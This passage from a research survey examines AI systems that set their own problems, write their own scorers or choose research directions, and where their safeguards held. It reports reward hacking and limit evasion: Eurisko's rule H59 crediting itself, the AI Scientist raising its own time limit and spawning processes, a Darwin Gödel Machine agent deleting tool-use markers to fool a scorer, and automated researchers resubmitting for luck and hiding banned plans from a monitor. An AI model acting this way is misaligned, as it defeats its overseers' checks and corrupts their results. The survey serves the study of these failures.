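| Field with 27 elements | 2.33 | 5.38 | 11.34 | 9.82 |

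The best hand-written measure favours concepts that take few steps to build. It scores a two-step concept at 1/2 and a ten-step one at 1/10, so it helps at first but discourages more complex concepts. The evolved measures did much better with basic arithmetic and finite fields. This is good evidence that a search can find useful measures of interestingness that people did not write. The results vary too much to show whether EvoAbstract improves on FunSearch.

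But the textbook list still defined success. A brilliant new concept would have scored nothing because it was not on the list, so the search rewarded measures for rediscovering known mathematics. Even the best measures gave too much weight to equality, which filled the theories with redundant or empty statements.

Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, learned from mathematicians' choices instead. The study used 3,205 theorems that contributors to Mathlib had marked as main results. It described every theorem by a set of measurements, such as the length of its statement and proof, and estimated its interest as

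I = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₖφₖ,

where each φ is a measurement and each w is a learned weight. In 78% of pairs from the same subfield, this formula ranked a marked theorem above an unmarked one; chance would give 50%. A judge model that saw only the statements managed 76%, and combining the two gave 81%.

The weights favoured theorems whose proofs were long compared with their statements and relied on long chains of earlier results from several subfields. Nearly the same weights predicted which theorems had names or appeared on curated lists. Mathematicians therefore seem to share much of their taste, at least as far as these measurements can capture it.

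Gangloff suggests using such weights to guide an exploring system, but the system could then search for statements merely because they score well on the formula. For example, a statement of the millionth digit of π is short and could need a very long formal proof, so it would score well on one of the favoured measurements, but few mathematicians would care about it.

The formula was also poor at choosing between close variants of a theorem. After Gangloff removed measurements that revealed the answer through the surrounding text, the formula ranked the human-chosen theorem first in 33% of groups, compared with 21% for random choice. This small advantage did not carry over to new kinds of variant. An exploring system could generate hundreds of variants, so it would have to make this choice constantly.

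New definitions were even harder to evaluate. A definition's importance was easier to judge from how often later work used it than from its form, but there is no later use to measure when a system first writes the definition.

### What a fixed checker still guarantees

A sound proof checker still guarantees that each accepted proof establishes its formal statement. Letting the system choose the statement removes one source of error, because there is no earlier question for the statement to misrepresent. That error let Aristotle prove an easier version of problem 124 than the one mathematicians wanted solved.

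The error can return when people describe the results in ordinary language, or judge a system by how many theorems it has proved. A system that wrote a million long "or" statements could accurately report a million new theorems.

The checker does not limit which subjects the system explores. In Absolute Zero's scheme, the puzzle of finding an input that gives 8051 is a small version of breaking an RSA key. A key too large for the model to factor would earn no reward, but as the model improved, the most rewarding numbers would get larger. The formula has no limit that would stop this growth at the sizes banks use. The models Zhao and colleagues trained were far too weak for this to matter, but a much stronger model with the same reward could reach dangerous problems without anyone choosing them.

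People can restrict a system's subject by limiting what the system can express. FERMAT, for example, can combine its starting concepts only through its fixed rules. However, a narrow subject is not always harmless, since FERMAT's subjects include number theory, which includes factoring.

People may also no longer be able to tell why the system chose a problem. AM listed its reasons on the agenda, and people can read FERMAT's interest measures as programs, but a trained conjecture writer's preferences are stored in its weights. Bailey and colleagues' method is easier to follow because each conjecture comes with the target problem it should help to solve.

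Their method also suggests a reasonable compromise in which people choose the target problems, the system writes its own practice problems, and people keep only the proofs of the targets. This restores human control over the search's output, although the practice still changes the prover's weights.

A system that writes its own problems can produce an unlimited variety of them, which may encourage reward-seeking if *Physics of RL* is right about the effects of varied training. Researchers could run Højmark and colleagues' test before and after such training. They should test the conjecture writer as well as the prover, since the writer is the model that learned to exploit its reward.

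## Systems that write or replace their own scoring functions

A system that chooses its own problems can still use a human-written scorer. Language models now write scorers too, and in some systems the scorer changes during the search. The safety of such a system depends on what checks each new scorer, which can be a person, a laboratory test, or nothing.

### Scorers that people approve

AlphaEvolve's users no longer have to write the scorer. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes the interface that the 11 mathematicians used, in which a person describes the problem and a setup assistant drafts the problem statement, the starting program and the scorer. The user can edit the drafts, ask for changes, and test them in a sandbox before starting the search. A person therefore approves these scorers rather than writing them, though AlphaEvolve still cannot change them during a run.

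Users may approve a drafted scorer with fairly little scrutiny. One mathematician deliberately wrote a quick description, expecting it to be easier to correct what the assistant drafted. This approach works only if the user can recognise mistakes in the draft. Some participants rarely wrote code, and one had only just discovered that users could edit the drafts by hand. The assistant's first draft was not always right, and when a participant asked it to update one function, it sometimes destroyed the rest of the scorer.

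The assistant also writes code that draws each candidate, and users relied heavily on these pictures. A picture can expose a mistake in the scorer, such as a high score for circles that overlap. But if the assistant has misunderstood the problem, the scorer and the picture may both be wrong in the same way. A user who can't read code could guard against this by trying the scorer on candidates whose correct scores are known. For example, a draft scorer for two-dimensional cap sets should give 4 to a four-point cap set and reject any set with three points on a line.

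### Proxy scorers checked against real tests

*Janus* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses measurements instead of a person's approval to decide which scorers to keep. It is for problems where a proper test is slow. A computer can check AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method in under a millisecond, but simulating one design for a tiny cavity that traps light takes about 10 hours, and testing one way of charging a battery takes about four days. At 10 hours each, the million proposals behind a FunSearch result would take more than 1,100 years to test one after another.

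The usual solution is a proxy, an easily computed scorer that predicts the result of the real test. But a search can exploit the mistakes of a fixed proxy. Liu and colleagues showed this with a protein that glows green. They trained a proxy on variants close to the natural protein and used it to guide a search. As the search moved away from the natural protein, the predicted brightness rose to about 5.6 while the measured brightness fell to about 2.9.

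Janus searches for proxies and candidates at the same time. A language model writes each proxy as a program, and Janus fits any adjustable numbers in it to the real test results so far. It then grades the proxy with the formula

F = λ₁(1 − R) + λ₂N + λ₃ρ.

R is large if the proxy's top few choices all fall well short of the true best candidate. N measures how well the proxy orders the top few, and ρ measures how well its whole ranking matches the real one. The λs are weights, with most of the weight on the first two terms because the proxy is used to pick out the best candidates.

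Between real tests, the model writes new candidates and a group of highly graded proxies scores them. Janus periodically chooses one for the real test, favouring candidates that have high predicted scores, are unusual, or have scores that are hard to predict. Sometimes it tests a candidate that no proxy has scored, in case all the proxies misjudge the same kinds of candidates. Once Janus has chosen a candidate, it discards that candidate's predicted score. Only candidates with a valid real result can join the population that the model builds on.

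Each result also changes how much Janus relies on the proxies that recommended the candidate. If a proxy has recommended n tested candidates of a similar kind, its record on those candidates gets a weight of n/(n + κ), and F gets the remaining weight. With κ = 5, the record would get half the weight after five tests and four-fifths after 20.

Liu and colleagues compared Janus with a similar search that used no proxies. The table shows how many real tests each needed to reach 99% of the proxy-free search's final improvement.

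| Task | Without proxies | Janus |
|---|---|---|
| Charging a battery | 82 | 32 |
| Managing a network queue | 222 | 100 |
| Separating two wavelengths of light | 48 | 40 |
| Running a chemical reactor | 15 | 3 |
| Restocking perishable goods | 29 | 5 |

The average saving was 59%, and Janus finished with a better result on every task. Each figure comes from only three runs, but the direction was the same every time. The proxies also improved. On the network task, they were scored on how well they ranked the top three of 40 later candidates, with 1 being perfect. The original proxy scored 0, and the best evolved proxy scored 0.69. The method needs a capable language model. With a weaker one, Janus trailed for much of the battery task, though it still finished ahead.

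A bad proxy can waste real tests or hide a good candidate, but it cannot get a false result accepted if the real test is sound. In the Janus experiments, however, every "real" test was a simulation. The battery task, for example, simulated a battery and used a formula to predict its lifetime from early wear. A search could exploit errors in that simulation just as it exploited the protein proxy, and Janus would not detect this.

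### Judge models as the only scorer

*Evolution without an Oracle* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes MADE, a system whose only score comes from a judge model's verdicts. AlphaEvolve can also use a judge model, but alongside exact scores.

Models tend to grade erratically when asked whether a chart is good. MADE therefore first splits the user's instruction into yes/no requirements, such as whether the chart is a scatter plot and whether it has a title. A judge model checks each candidate against these requirements, and the score is the fraction met. The judge also writes comments, which the proposer uses to revise the candidate. In the experiments, the small model GPT-4.1-nano wrote the candidates and the more capable GPT-4o judged them. Each search kept four candidates and ran for three rounds.

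| Test | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software projects (DevAI) | Requirements met | 48.5% | 61.9% |
| Software projects (DevAI) | Whole projects completed | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| Reasoning and other skills (BigGen) | Average grade out of 5 | 4.28 | 4.90 |
| Hard instructions (InfoBench) | Answers that met every constraint | 72% | 95% |
| Charts (MatPlotBench) | Average grade out of 100 | 46.2 | 59.9 |

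For software, "before" means the best of the first four candidates. For the other tests, it means a single answer from a language model.

Most of these gains look large, but the judge that guided the search also graded the final BigGen answers and charts. A search that raised the judge's scores without improving the outputs would have produced the same gains. On the software tasks, MADE met more of the requirements, but the number of completed projects fell from two out of 55 to one. That difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that meeting more requirements led to more finished software.

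Zhao and colleagues checked the judge's consistency by having it grade the same charts repeatedly, once with extra randomness in its answers and once with noise added to the images. The agreement between its grades was 0.90 and 0.93, where 1 is perfect. This judge was much more consistent than the one Brown and colleagues used for bijections. But a judge can be consistent without being accurate, for example if it always gives high grades to blue charts. Comparing its grades with people's would be a better test of accuracy, but the paper reports no such comparison.

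Even an accurate judge is unreliable when good candidates are rare. Suppose a judge passes every good candidate and 5% of bad ones. If one candidate in ten is good, about 69% of those that pass are good. If one in 100 is good, about 17% are. If one in a million is good, only about one in 50,000 of those that pass is good. A judge that works well on charts and everyday instructions could therefore be nearly useless as the only scorer for an open research problem.

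### Eurisko and the value of its own rules

Eurisko, the successor to Lenat's AM, could change much of its own scoring. According to Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983), the program stored its knowledge as concepts, each with a "Worth" of up to 1,000. Its rules of thumb were concepts too, so they could examine, change and create other rules. They also had full access to the program's code.

In some subjects, an outside test determined what a concept was worth. Eurisko designed fleets of spaceships for a war game and tested them in simulated battles. As ships with energy guns kept losing, the Worth of energy guns fell from 500 to 100. Eurisko's fleets won national tournaments in 1981 and 1982, partly by using loopholes in the rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko put 101 people on ships that needed 99, and the first hit still left enough crew.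 Exploiting the rules was fair because the aim was to win the game, but Lenat recognised that most of these discoveries would not apply to real ships.

The rules' own Worth was easier to manipulate. Eurisko kept a record of what had created each concept. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the computer with a mind of its own*, all the records named Lenat at first, but as the program ran, more and more of them named one of its rules.

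H59, one of the first rules that Eurisko created, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat could not see why until he watched it closely and found that whenever a new conjecture had a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This required no planning. Worth depended partly on a record that the rules could edit, so a rule that edited the record in its own favour received a high Worth.

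This kind of cheating was hard to prevent because the rules could also change any safeguard Lenat added. He eventually put a small amount of code where the rest of the program could not modify it, which made part of the scoring fixed again.

Eurisko was better at correcting changes that had measurable effects. It once loosened a successful rule by replacing "and" with "or" in the rule's first, quick test of relevance. The new version passed that test much more often but was actually relevant no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it and created rules against making similar changes. In another case, a new rule recommended deleting every rule the program had created, and by luck that rule was among the first Eurisko deleted.

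Lenat also took part in the scoring. About every 12 hours of computing on the war game, he removed rules he considered invalid and rewarded those he understood and liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the tournament victory. Eurisko is therefore weak evidence of what a program could achieve by revising its scoring without human help, though it is still good evidence that even a simple program can find a way to inflate its own scores.

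### What scores the scorer

When a system selects among scoring functions, it needs a check to evaluate them. If the system can change that check as well, it needs another check above it. The chain ends with a check that the system cannot change, and safety depends on how good that final check is.

| System | What assesses the scorer | What the system cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve with its setup assistant | The critique agent and the user | The approved scorer, during a run |
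| Janus | Agreement with real tests | The real test and the formula for grading proxies |
| MADE | Nothing during the search | The judge's weights and the list of requirements |
| Eurisko | Test results, other rules and Lenat | The protected code, once Lenat had added it |

*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes such systems as two nested searches. The inner search looks for a candidate x with a high score Ψ(x, λ) under the current scoring rule λ. The outer search looks for the λ that leads to candidates with a high value of Φ, an outside evaluation such as an experiment. If Φ is sound, a bad scoring rule will eventually produce candidates with low Φ values, and the outer search can replace the rule. Without a sound Φ, both searches could keep favoring worthless candidates indefinitely. According to the survey, systems that revise their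 own criteria are also harder to audit.

A scorer cannot distinguish between candidates with equal scores, and a system that chooses between scorers has the same problem. Two proxies that rank every tested candidate identically will receive the same grade from Janus, even if one is badly wrong about a new kind of candidate. Janus can find the error later, because it runs real tests on the candidates its proxies recommend.

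Zhang and colleagues, whose system searched for programs that solve logic puzzles, used agreement between scorers instead. They point out that adding a score for the scorers just moves the risk of reward hacking up one level. Their system therefore has a language model write many scorers and combines their rankings. Each scorer's weight is proportional to

max(m, 0) × 0.9ᵃ,

where m is the median correlation between its ranking and each of the others, and a is its age in rounds. A scorer that mostly disagrees with the rest gets no weight. This corrected at least one serious mistake: the program that the expert's fixed score had ranked second without tests on large puzzles came 172nd in the combined ranking.

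Agreement among scorers helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose that, of ten scorers of the same age, seven share an error and three are right. The correlation is 0.9 within each group and 0.1 between the groups. Each of the seven has six correlations of 0.9 and three of 0.1, so its median is 0.9. Each of the three has two of 0.9 and seven of 0.1, so its median is 0.1. If each scorer is weighted by its median, the seven have a total weight of 7 × 0.9 = 6.3 and the three have 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. The correct scorers therefore have less than 5% of the vote, although they make up 30% of the group.

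Zhang and colleagues recognise this danger and use another agent to adjust the weights. But that agent runs on GPT-5.2, the same model that writes the scorers, so it may well share their errors. Scorers written by several models would be safer, though the models might still have learned some of the same mistakes.

### The case for generated scorers

The best argument for generated scorers is that people often don't know what to measure when they begin. Du and colleagues, who found that fixed objectives led to poor antibiotics, argue that choosing objectives is a search that scientists currently do by trial and error. Their system, SAGA, has agents that analyse the latest results, propose new objectives and turn them into scoring programs. Scientists can help analyse results and choose objectives, comment only on the analysis, or leave everything to the agents.

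SAGA's generated scores guide the search, but laboratory tests check the results independently. Du and colleagues made 28 of its proposed antibiotics. Four stopped more than 80% of bacterial growth when combined with a substance that weakens the bacteria's outer membrane, and one of the four also did little harm to human cells. In another project, three of 24 designed nanobodies (small antibody fragments) bound to their target. SAGA's final score separated these three from the others better than any single standard measure, but three successes are too few to show that the score is reliable. The laboratory tests covered only SAGA's designs, so they don't show how many successes a fixed scorer would have produced.

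A language model can also build scientific knowledge into a scorer before there is much data, which is a considerable advantage when experiments are slow. In one of the Janus experiments, the task was to predict how many computers could send data at once before a network began losing it. Liu and colleagues gave several methods the same 12 simulations and tested them on eight new network settings. A formula written by a language model was off by half a step on average, while the best standard statistical method was off by just over two steps.

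Generated scorers can also help people who could not write one themselves. A participant in the AlphaEvolve study said that without the assistant they "would have never really gotten anywhere". Checking a generated scorer takes less skill than writing one, especially if the user already knows what some of the scores should be.

Slow testing is a weaker reason to use generated scorers in pure mathematics, where exact tests are usually fast. Generated scorers would be more useful for qualities with no exact test, such as whether a bijection explains anything. A judge could probably answer a narrow question, such as whether the program searches through a list of paths, more reliably than it could grade the whole program. People could use the answers to guide the search and still require every accepted bijection to pass an exact test. As in Janus, a bad generated scorer would then waste effort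 without letting an invalid result through.

This arrangement protects only the results. A generated scorer is a program, so running it can have side effects, just as running a candidate can. Janus runs each new proxy under a time limit, but that alone would not stop a proxy from copying files, so generated scorers need a sandbox too.

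## Systems that choose their own research directions

A system that writes its own scorers may still be working on a question people gave it. Research agents also choose what to investigate, or at least how. Three well-documented agents do machine-learning research instead of mathematics, so they rely on noisy measurements where a mathematical system could use a proof checker. The limits people set for these agents would also matter for agents doing mathematics.

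### The AI Scientist

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, describe a system that turns a broad topic into finished research papers. People give it a small working program, such as one that trains a language model on the works of Shakespeare. The system then works in four stages:

1. A language model proposes research ideas and scores its own ideas for interest, novelty and feasibility. It searches a database of papers and discards ideas that are too close to published work.
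2. A coding assistant edits the program and runs up to five rounds of experiments, taking notes after each. If an experiment crashes or runs out of time, the assistant sees the error and has up to four chances to fix the code.
3. The assistant writes a paper from its notes and plots.
4. A judge model reviews the paper using a leading conference's guidelines. Its scores can influence the next ideas.

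The AI Scientist produced hundreds of papers in a week, at under $15 each. A language model scores both its ideas and its finished papers, so no exact test determines which direction it takes.

The system can still find directions that people value. One of its papers was about grokking, in which a neural network suddenly learns to generalise long after it has memorised its training examples, and proposed tracking how compactly the network could be described. Lu and colleagues found the idea especially interesting, but the system's paper measured compactness crudely and contained an invented plot. Months later, human researchers published effectively the same idea with better execution, as Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Finds A Way*. One match among hundreds of papers is only modest evidence of good judgement, and the system often proposed very similar ideas in different runs.

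### Limits that the system could edit

The researchers limited each experiment to two hours. When experiments took too long, the AI Scientist sometimes tried to extend the limit instead of making the code faster. In one case it changed the limit to four hours. In another run, it made its script relaunch itself, which started more and more processes until a person had to intervene. A third run saved a copy of the model after every training step and filled nearly a terabyte of storage.

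These edits are weak evidence of wider aims. The system had sent the time-out error back to the coding assistant with an instruction to fix the code, and raising the limit is a literal way to do that. More time also helped with the assigned experiment. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis predicts this kind of behaviour even from a system with a modest goal.

The edits are better evidence about where to put a limit. The time limit was never fixed, because the system could rewrite the code that set it. If the operating system had stopped each experiment from outside, editing the script would not have given the system more time.

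Lu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the AI Scientist had "minimal direct sandboxing", but Dharna and colleagues, two of whom helped build it, describe a controlled sandbox. The protection in place did not prevent runaway processes or cap storage. Lu and colleagues recommended running the system in a container, limiting its storage, and blocking internet access except to the database of papers.

The researchers also acknowledged that the lack of guardrails had helped. They had forgotten to create a results folder for one set of experiments, and in every run that produced a paper, the system found and fixed the mistake. A stricter system might have stopped at the missing folder.

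A sandbox would not address their most serious warning. If people connected such a system to an automated biology laboratory and asked it for interesting new materials, it could create a dangerous virus or poison without anyone intending it. The system would need access to the laboratory to do the task, even inside a sandbox.

### Passing peer review

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) describes a later version that no longer needs a starting program. The researchers gave it only the theme of a workshop at a machine-learning conference, and it chose its own questions within it. They submitted three of its papers to the workshop with the organisers' permission. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI, but not which ones.

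One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which would probably have been enough for acceptance at the workshop, which accepts 70% of submissions. The other two scored too low. The researchers judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32%. They withdrew the successful paper, as they had planned to do regardless of the outcome. Sakana AI, the company that led the work, also watermarks the system's papers and has called for clear norms on AI-generated research.

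People chose the most promising outputs at every stage. The researchers rightly point out that without this filtering the system would have written the same three papers, along with many others, at a greater total cost. But somebody would then have had to find the three good papers among the rest, and recognising which direction has worked is a large part of choosing one.

The judge model could not have done this job well. On papers from 2025, it agreed with the conference's decisions about as often as human reviewers agree with each other, with a balanced accuracy of 66% for both. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on accepted and rejected papers.) But the two made opposite kinds of error:

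| Reviewer | Good papers accepted | Weak papers accepted | Good papers among those accepted, if 10% are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model | 83% | 52% | 15% |
| People | 48% | 17% | 24% |

The last column covers the case where both reviewers make the same errors on AI-generated papers. Selecting the papers the judge model approves would then raise the share of good papers from 10% to only 15%. A system that chose its next direction from these verdicts would mostly build on weak papers.

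### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine chooses how to improve its own code. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, consider such proofs impossible in practice and judge changes by test scores instead.

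The system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a model with fixed weights and a program that lets the model run commands and edit files. The agent can rewrite this program, including its tools and workflow. In each round, a search rule picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads its test records, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and archives it if it can still edit code.

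After 80 rounds on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, the best agent solved 50% of the test tasks, up from 20%. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improved agents could edit files more precisely. Some also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best one.

Part of the Polyglot gain was specific to the tasks used in the search. On those 50 tasks, the score rose by 24 points, from 14% to 38%, compared with 16.5 points on the full benchmark. But much of the improvement was general. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best SWE-bench agent solved 59.5% of tasks and the original agent solved 19%.

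The researchers also asked the system to stop the model from falsely reporting that it had used a tool. When its input was very long, the model sometimes claimed, for example, that it had run tests and they had passed, when it had not run any. The agent's program recorded markers whenever it really used a tool, so the scorer detected false reports by looking for those markers in the model's own text, where they showed that the model was imitating a tool report.

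One agent made real progress and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another got a perfect score after only two changes to the code by removing the markers, which its instructions had forbidden. The scorer then detected no signs of false reports, but the underlying problem remained.

The researchers had already hidden the scorer's code from the agents, because this kind of cheating was more common when agents could read the code. The scorer never changed, but it failed because it depended on a record that the agent could edit. Eurisko's rule H59 gained credit in a similar way, by editing the list of discoverers. Recording tool use in a separate program, outside the agent's code, would have prevented this cheating.

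Zhang and colleagues suggest giving such systems a part that the systems themselves cannot modify and that can evaluate and stop the rest. Lenat arrived at a similar solution for Eurisko. Zhang's group reports no harmful or malicious behaviour in its agents, which ran in sandboxes with strict time limits.

### Editing the improvement procedure

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change the step that determined how an agent looked for its next improvement. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes that step editable, so the system can also change how it improves itself. In the paper's experiments, the system developed a memory for lessons from earlier attempts and a way to track which changes had worked.

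The researchers then tested whether these procedures helped on a new task, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. Agents began with a score of zero because they did not answer in the required format. After 50 rounds with a procedure developed on other tasks, the best agents matched the human grade 63% of the time, while those produced with the original procedure typically still scored zero. When the system could keep revising its procedure for 200 rounds, it reached 61% starting from scratch and 64% starting from the borrowed procedure. The borrowed procedure therefore seems mainly to have saved time.

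In the main experiments, people still fixed the scorer and the search rule, but preliminary trials let the system revise the search rule too. Another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, guides its search with a measure of whole lineages of agents, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

In the third design, the question is fixed but agents choose their methods freely. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to find ways of training other models to behave better. People chose ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), and three to five public benchmarks to measure each one.

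Four agents survey the research on a behaviour, then five others work on it in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent reads the survey and a leaderboard of earlier results, chooses a method, and describes it in a short paper before seeing its results. A monitor, also based on Claude Opus 4.8, reads the code and rejects banned shortcuts, such as training on benchmark questions or copying a stronger model. The agent's program then trains a small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scores it.

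The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

(score − starting score) / (1 − starting score).

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has achieved half of the possible improvement. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares across benchmarks, which is lower when progress is uneven. Shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43. If the model's score on even one benchmark does not improve, the overall score is zero.

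Chen and colleagues report that the best methods achieved between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the possible improvement. The main safeguard was an additional benchmark for each behaviour that the agents never saw. The top method improved the model's score on this benchmark in all ten cases. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. This is strong evidence that scoring a method in several ways, then testing it on something new, can produce real improvements.

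A check for harmful side effects was less reliable. It was meant to reject any method that made a model worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. All ten reported methods passed, even though the score for following instructions fell for every one, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. With only 200 test prompts, the check could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points. If the methods had no effect and the results were independent, the chance of ten falls in a row would be 1 in 1,024. The results were not fully independent, because they shared prompts and sometimes models, but the pattern still suggests real damage that the check missed because it judged each method separately.

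### Starting from human ideas

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the agents did better when a person chose their starting direction. They collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, each with at least a year's experience in AI safety and a published paper on one of the behaviours. The ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours. In 30 runs, the agents had to try one of these ideas first and could then modify or abandon it. In another 30 runs, they chose their own starting point. The agents performed about equally well in both sets of runs.

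This suggests that the agents did not need help choosing a method. It is weak evidence of whether they could choose a good question, because people had already chosen the behaviours and the benchmarks. Both groups also read the same kind of survey, which may have led them towards similar methods. Agents with a free choice mostly followed the dominant approach in the literature. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used the same basic technique, and for power-seeking 95% did.

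The agents' best methods also beat the best human idea for all seven behaviours, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, since the researchers spent up to eight hours on an idea but could not test and revise it. A fairer test would let people revise their ideas after seeing results. The winning method was also the best of about 150, so some of its lead would have been luck. If 150 methods were equally good and random variation typically moved each score by 2 points, the highest score would be about 5 points too high.

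### Cheating by the automated researchers

After the runs, a monitor searched the agents' work and reasoning for cheating. It caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%, and some of these involved more than one kind:

- In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. One described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".
- In ten, it wrote training data that imitated a benchmark's format.
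- In eight, it tried to disguise a banned plan from the monitor that approved methods.

Resubmitting can inflate a score because, with the same 2-point variation, the best of ten submissions would score about 3 points too high on average. Only one cheating method reached the top three on a leaderboard, through a lucky resubmission, and no cheating method became the reported method for a behaviour. A lucky score on one set of questions does not help on another, so the held-out benchmark would also have shown that most of the gain was luck.

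The true rate of cheating could be higher than 2.4%, because the monitor may have missed some cases. Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a researcher model that pursued reward more strongly might tamper with the scoring. A model like Hacker-Opus, which attacked other computers to get test answers, would be a much harder test of these safeguards.

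In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for a more capable model close to release, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, its best attempt scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten behaviours, close to the released model's 72%. The same audit had guided the search, so this is weaker evidence than the held-out results. If a kind of bad behaviour has no benchmark, an agent also has no score to improve, and could leave the behaviour in place or make it worse.

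### Which limits held

None of these systems fully controls its research direction. The table shows how people divided the work and where the limits were insufficient.

| System | What it chooses | What people fix | What the limits did not prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist | Ideas, experiments and conclusions | The broad topic and the reviewing procedure | Edited time limits, runaway processes and invented results |
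| Darwin Gödel Machine | Changes to its own code | The tests, the search rule and the model's weights | Removing the record that a scorer relied on |
| Hyperagents | Changes to its code and to how it improves | The tests, the weights and, in the main experiments, the search rule | Possible overfitting to the training tasks |
| Automated alignment researchers | Training methods and data | The behaviours, benchmarks, rules and training time | Lucky resubmissions and worse instruction-following |

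The AI Scientist and the Darwin Gödel Machine got around limits that depended on code they could edit. The operating system kept the held-out data separate, so the automated researchers could not reach it. Their training still damaged instruction-following, because the check was too imprecise to detect the damage.

A system can get around a limit even if it doesn't choose its own research direction. Alex Novikov, one of FunSearch's developers, told Dharna and colleagues that FunSearch had found where the computer stored the correct answer to a problem and changed that answer to make it easier to match. A research agent's greater freedom gives it more opportunities to do this, because it also writes its experiments, keeps its own records and reports its own results.

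Some of these problems would be easier to prevent in mathematics. Resubmitting the same proof gains nothing, because a sound proof checker gives the same output every time. An agent that made up a result could not produce a formal proof of it unless it happened to be true. But a proof checker cannot determine whether a line of research is worth following, and a judge model as lenient as the AI Scientist's reviewer would approve many that are not.

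A held-out test might help with choosing research directions. People could withhold some known theorems from the agent, let it develop definitions and lemmas in a direction of its own, and then measure whether these make the theorems easier to prove. To score well, the agent's work would have to be useful for something other than its own goals. The test would miss valuable directions unrelated to the chosen theorems, and the agent may have already been trained on many of those theorems.
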